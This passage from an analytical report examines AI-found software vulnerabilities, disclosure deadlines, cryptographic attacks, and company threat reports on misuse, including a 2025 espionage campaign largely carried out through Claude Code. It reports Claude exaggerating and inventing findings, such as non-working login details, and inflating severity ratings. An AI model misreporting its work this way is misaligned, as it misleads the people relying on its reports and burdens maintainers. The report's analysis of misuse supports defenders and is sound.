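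The criticism of severity ratings is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In May, Anthropic's own review covered 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094, or 62%, as high or critical. This larger sample suggests that Carlini and colleagues' April estimate of how many serious flaws remained, based on 198 reports, was too high.

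Anthropic also missed its own deadlines. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that by June, ten unpublished findings had passed the 90-day limit and 168 more were due within a month. In November, Anthropic confirmed that it was still holding overdue reports of serious flaws, without saying how many, and gave the maintainers 30 more days. The extra time may have been kind to the maintainers, but deadlines put little pressure on anyone if the finder regularly ignores them.

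VulnCheck credits 442 CVEs to Anthropic. It found evidence of exploitation for only two of them and concludes that the danger was overstated. The low number could mean that the flaws weren't very useful to attackers, or that private reporting worked and users installed the patches in time. VulnCheck's count also leaves out many flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own products and fixed quietly.

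### The load on maintainers

Checking a report takes time even when the report is wrong. In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws because it didn't have enough people. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the company's response, OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed, model-written reports to projects that sign up. Maintainers get the reports sooner this way, but they have to check them themselves.

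Maintainers also received reports, probably more than a thousand, of flaws that Anthropic had already found and logged separately. Poireault reports that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports by early October. The dashboard showed only 3,225 direct reports in November, after the company discovered that many duplicated its other findings and stopped counting them.

The file-transfer program curl joined OSS Scanner in the autumn and soon received 45 reports of vulnerabilities in a single email. Anthropic's system had rated 44 of them low severity and one medium. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post by the project's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, gives the final verdicts:

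| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. VulnCheck had cited an interim count of 19 rejections among 34 reports, which made the scanner look inaccurate. In the full results, the scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%) but a vulnerability in only five (11%). Stenberg considered the reports high quality but thought the scanner classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The curl team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so another project might have confirmed more.

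All 41 reports are useful to a project that fixes ordinary bugs. But maintainers have to handle vulnerability reports before other work, so labelling 36 bugs as vulnerabilities takes up time they could have spent on more serious problems. Stenberg's team is considering leaving the service if future findings are as trivial.

Many other people also report flaws they find with AI tools. Stenberg notes that someone else would probably have found and reported the same 45 problems. In October, curl, one of the internet's most widely used programs, stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because of an "avalanche" of reports (daniel.haxx.se). It asked people to post these flaws publicly instead, and now uses coordinated disclosure only for its most serious flaws. Public posts let anyone help with the fixes, but attackers can read them too. That is a reasonable trade-off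 for minor flaws.

Shorter deadlines will add to the pressure. Anthropic promises to include patches where it can and to agree on a manageable pace before sending a large batch. The new limits also don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the company didn't say what deadline those findings have. The exception could cover a large share of Anthropic's reports, since 63% of them so far had no outside review.

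### What Glasswing partners may share

Partners in Project Glasswing initially had to keep their findings within the programme, so a bank that discovered a flaw in a widely used product couldn't freely warn other banks. Anthropic later relaxed these terms, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Partners may now tell other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media and the public, as long as they follow responsible-disclosure norms.

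The change helps organisations that never got access to the model, though they depend on a partner choosing to tell them. The 40 to 50 organisations then in the programme still learned about flaws first. The Next Web reports that regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing because the old terms left out most bank supervisors.

### Flaws in cryptographic designs

A patch can fix a mistake in one program's code. But a mistake in the design of an encryption or signature scheme affects every program that follows the design correctly. The only full remedy may be to replace the scheme, which requires a new standard and changes at both ends of every connection. Replacing an encryption scheme doesn't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

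A 30-day deadline makes little sense for such a flaw. Anthropic agrees on a separate timeline with the maker when a fix requires changing a technical specification. Silvanovich says that Project Zero has made rare exceptions to its own deadlines, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

The attack on HAWK was unusually easy to decide to publish because nobody had deployed HAWK, so no users were at risk. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that would resist attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model use. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles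 the attacker's work, so halving 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Publishing the attack may have prevented a weak scheme from becoming a standard.

The results that Anthropic published on 30 November were more delicate because they concerned lattices, the mathematics behind new standards that organisations are already adopting. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) describes four papers, one presenting a new attack and three supporting the security of some lattice systems. A computer check had shown that the proofs were correct, but experts still had to work out whether the attack threatened any system in use.

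A panel of cryptographers considered that question in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel found the attack, which would need a quantum computer, doesn't break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant systems. The assessment is dated November, so the panel had probably seen the work before the public did. On 3 December, NIST said it had done its own assessment and remained confident in its standards.

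Early expert review was useful even though there was nothing to patch. Without the panel's assessment, some organisations might have read about a new attack on lattices, delayed their move to lattice-based cryptography, and kept using older systems that a quantum computer could break.

That same week, US officials urged organisations to switch faster because of other, still unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's lattice work and that US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The officials' warning gives organisations a reason to start a slow and expensive change without telling attackers what to look for, but outsiders cannot judge how urgent the change is.

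## Reporting misuse by real users

AI companies also find cyber misuse among their own customers, because many attackers need an account to use a model. The companies ban the attackers they catch and describe some of the cases in threat reports.

### How a company finds attackers

The search for misuse usually starts with classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk. Investigators then look into suspicious accounts, try to identify who is behind them, and warn victims where they can. For Gemini, Google combines classifiers with protections inside the model and disables malicious accounts.

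Outside evidence sometimes confirms a case. OpenAI (2025) linked a cluster of ChatGPT accounts to hacking groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. At least one account was reportedly opened with an email address that had also been used to send phishing messages. A match like this is more convincing than a company's interpretation of its own logs alone, because the companies collected their evidence separately.

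A test score is a share of a known total because the number of tasks and attempts is fixed. A company's threat report has no such total, since it covers only people who used the company's models, got caught and seemed worth writing about. The number of cases can rise because attackers are doing more or because the company is catching more of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also points out that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, so each company may see only part of it.

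### The November 2025 espionage case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them and notified victims and the authorities.

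Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work and giving permission to continue.

The company based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but didn't publish the calculation. The estimate also leaves out the software that the hackers built around Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built this software and that it was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. That fits the estimate, because a person who does only 10–20% of the work can cover five to ten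 times as much.

The spies also had to check Claude's claims themselves, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. Most hacking tests don't measure this extra work, because the grading software rejects false answers.

### What defenders wanted to know

Anthropic did not name the victims or publish indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no "actionable intelligence" and that existing tools could already detect the techniques. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for going public but said defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated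 or how often people had to step in.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That helps those organisations, but not a hospital without such an agreement. Outsiders also can't check the attribution to China. Klein cited similarities to earlier Chinese operations and a pattern of work during weekday office hours, but said he couldn't disclose all the evidence.

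Beaumont's two complaints partly offset each other, because defenders lose less by not having the indicators if existing tools already catch the techniques. Easterly's questions are harder to dismiss, because the answers would show how much the model had helped. Some of the material she wanted, such as the attackers' prompts, could teach other attackers, but Anthropic could have published a count of human interventions at little risk.

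The opening of CyberScoop's article exaggerates the case. It says Anthropic claimed the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but the company had claimed about 30 targets and a handful of breaches.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted the attention. A simpler possibility is that Claude was the best tool available. Hackers who run a model on their own computers don't appear in any AI company's logs, so the published cases may not represent what states are doing.

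### The newest threat reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much more detail. It is 154 pages long, compared with 13 for the espionage report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several groups, which addresses much of Beaumont's complaint. It also included snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

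Anthropic still mostly identifies victims by industry or region, but it often gives the scale of the damage. A suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Chinese-speaking operators targeted about 50 organisations. A single French-speaking activist copied about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

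Anthropic describes these as its "most notable and novel" cases, so they can't show what an average attacker does with Claude. The company tries to assess uplift by asking how much AI increased the speed, breadth and depth of an attack. But nobody can rerun a real attack without the model, so these cases lack the comparison group that the RAND trial of chatbot users had.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and points to their safeguards as a reason. The safeguards probably helped, but attackers also had little time to misuse the models. The report covers activity up to August. Fable had been public only since June, with a break during the export-control dispute, and Mythos was available only to selected users. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, because stolen access makes an attacker's activity look like a legitimate customer's. One activist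 ran a campaign for a month entirely on access stolen from such customers.

OpenAI's recent reports cover less hacking. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign, with a separate section on the impact of each. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams, influence campaigns and the targeting of individuals. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which did include hacking, OpenAI found that attackers were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. In Anthropic's latest cases, attackers went further and built operations around the model.

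Google can also see attacks from the victim's side through Mandiant, its company that helps organisations recover from break-ins. The May 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on Mandiant's work as well as data from Gemini. That month, Google reported the first zero-day exploit it believed attackers had developed with AI. It didn't think they had used Gemini, according to a Fortune article quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. If so, Google would have missed the case if it had looked only at Gemini's logs.

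In September, Google said it had not yet seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish (eSecurity Planet, *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*). The November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", and the company announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". But Mancini (2026) explains in The Hill that the threshold is "Stage 5", at which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator still involved. The 2025 espionage campaign would probably have met that definition. A stage also describes the most advanced activity analysts have seen, so it doesn't show how common such attacks are.

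All three companies sell AI models, and Google used its November announcement to promote a security product. Semafor points out that disclosing bad news can make a company look transparent, although vague disclosures can backfire. These incentives are a reason to trust the counts of victims and stolen records more than the slogans, though they don't make the reported cases false.

### What 832 banned users did

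Individual cases can't show which uses of AI are common. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each user's actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

Avoiding detection was the most common category, appearing in 84.4% of accounts. Users were developing attack tools, mostly malware, in 69% of accounts. Only 54 users, or 6.5%, had Claude help them move from one machine to another inside a network.

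Cyber ranges focus on that last skill, and the British institute's ranges had nobody watching for intruders. Rodriguez and colleagues warned in 2025 that tests neglected evasion, and these figures support that warning. But the accounts date from before any model had completed the institute's ranges, and more users may ask for help inside networks as models get better at long attacks.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. A larger share is not enough to infer, as they do, that the number of attackers using AI is growing. For example, if 500 of the accounts came from the first half and 332 from the second, the number with at least medium risk would have risen only from about 165 to 186. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may also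 have contributed to the rise, and they included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

The score adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score highly for producing working malware that nobody used. Scoring accounts this way is sensible for deciding which to investigate first, but a rise in the average score doesn't mean that victims lost more.

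### Do test results predict harm?

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an evaluation gap, in which results from tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. In the espionage case, for example, a group using Claude was already breaking into real organisations in September 2025, when no model had completed either of the British institute's first two ranges.

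The attackers didn't need a model that could finish an attack alone, because they could check its work and direct it. The range results were accurate about what models could do alone, and the RAND trial was probably accurate about novices using chatbots. Neither tested a skilled team with its own software, the combination that succeeded.

High test scores don't always mean that a model is causing harm. Mythos Preview scored far higher than earlier models, but Anthropic has found no cases of people using it for criminal hacking. Harm also depends on who can get the model, what they want to do and how well their targets are defended.

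So far, most known attacks have not required the skills that the hardest tests measure. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August 2026 that the campaigns observed had exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They concluded that AI did not yet give attackers a way into well-maintained systems. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, similarly said in November that attackers were mainly exploiting unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale.

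There are now exceptions, including the zero-day that Google reported in May. Anthropic found that the French-speaking activist had used a previously undocumented flaw to break into at least four websites. The Chinese-speaking group had confirmed, in its own laboratory, several zero-days in a security product. Tests of finding and exploiting new flaws therefore measure a capability that attackers have begun to use, but these few cases can't show how much harm a higher score will lead to.

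### What a steady 1.4% means

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports VulnCheck figures showing that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

Although the share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady at 1.4%, the number exploited roughly doubled, from about 700 of 50,000 to about 1,400 of 100,000. If attackers had ignored all the extra flaws, the share would have fallen to about 0.7%.

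Attacks and losses may not have doubled. In VulnCheck's share, a flaw used against one company counts the same as one used against a thousand. Researchers with better tools may also have recorded flaws that criminals were already using unnoticed, which would raise the count without any new attacks. But the final number may be higher, because 2026 wasn't over and attackers had had little time to exploit the most recent flaws.

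At the same 1.4% rate, attackers would be expected to have exploited about six of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, but VulnCheck found two that had been exploited. If that rate applied, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing two or fewer, though many of these flaws are recent, so attackers have had less time to exploit them.

### Better evidence

Companies would first need to agree on what they are counting. Anthropic reports percentages of work and a risk score, while Google reports stages, and these measures can't be converted into one another. "AI-enabled" is too broad to be a useful category. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Hultquist says that all attackers now probably use AI in some capacity. A common incident form could record which stages the AI carried out, how often people stepped in and whether the attack succeeded. Guru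 and colleagues note that ATT&CK has no category for an AI directing an attack by itself, and Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK.

Counts of banned accounts are also hard to interpret without denominators, so a company could publish the number of accounts it banned for cyber misuse alongside the number it investigated and the number of active users. It could also check a random sample of accounts every quarter by the same method, so that better detection would not be mistaken for a rise in misuse.

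Data from victims would show how much harm the attacks did. An AI company may not know what happened to the stolen data, even though it sees the attacker's requests. The people who clean up after a break-in see the damage but may not know which model the attacker used. Some sharing has begun; for example, Anthropic contributed results from its study of banned accounts to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches.

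Unlike either group, insurers know how many customers they cover and how much they pay out, so they could calculate attacks per thousand customers and the average loss, even when nobody knows whether the attacker used AI. Insured companies aren't typical of all victims, and losses can rise for many reasons besides AI. But if AI is driving an increase, claims should grow fastest for the kinds of attack that models have become good at, and those could be predicted from developers' test results before the claims arrive.
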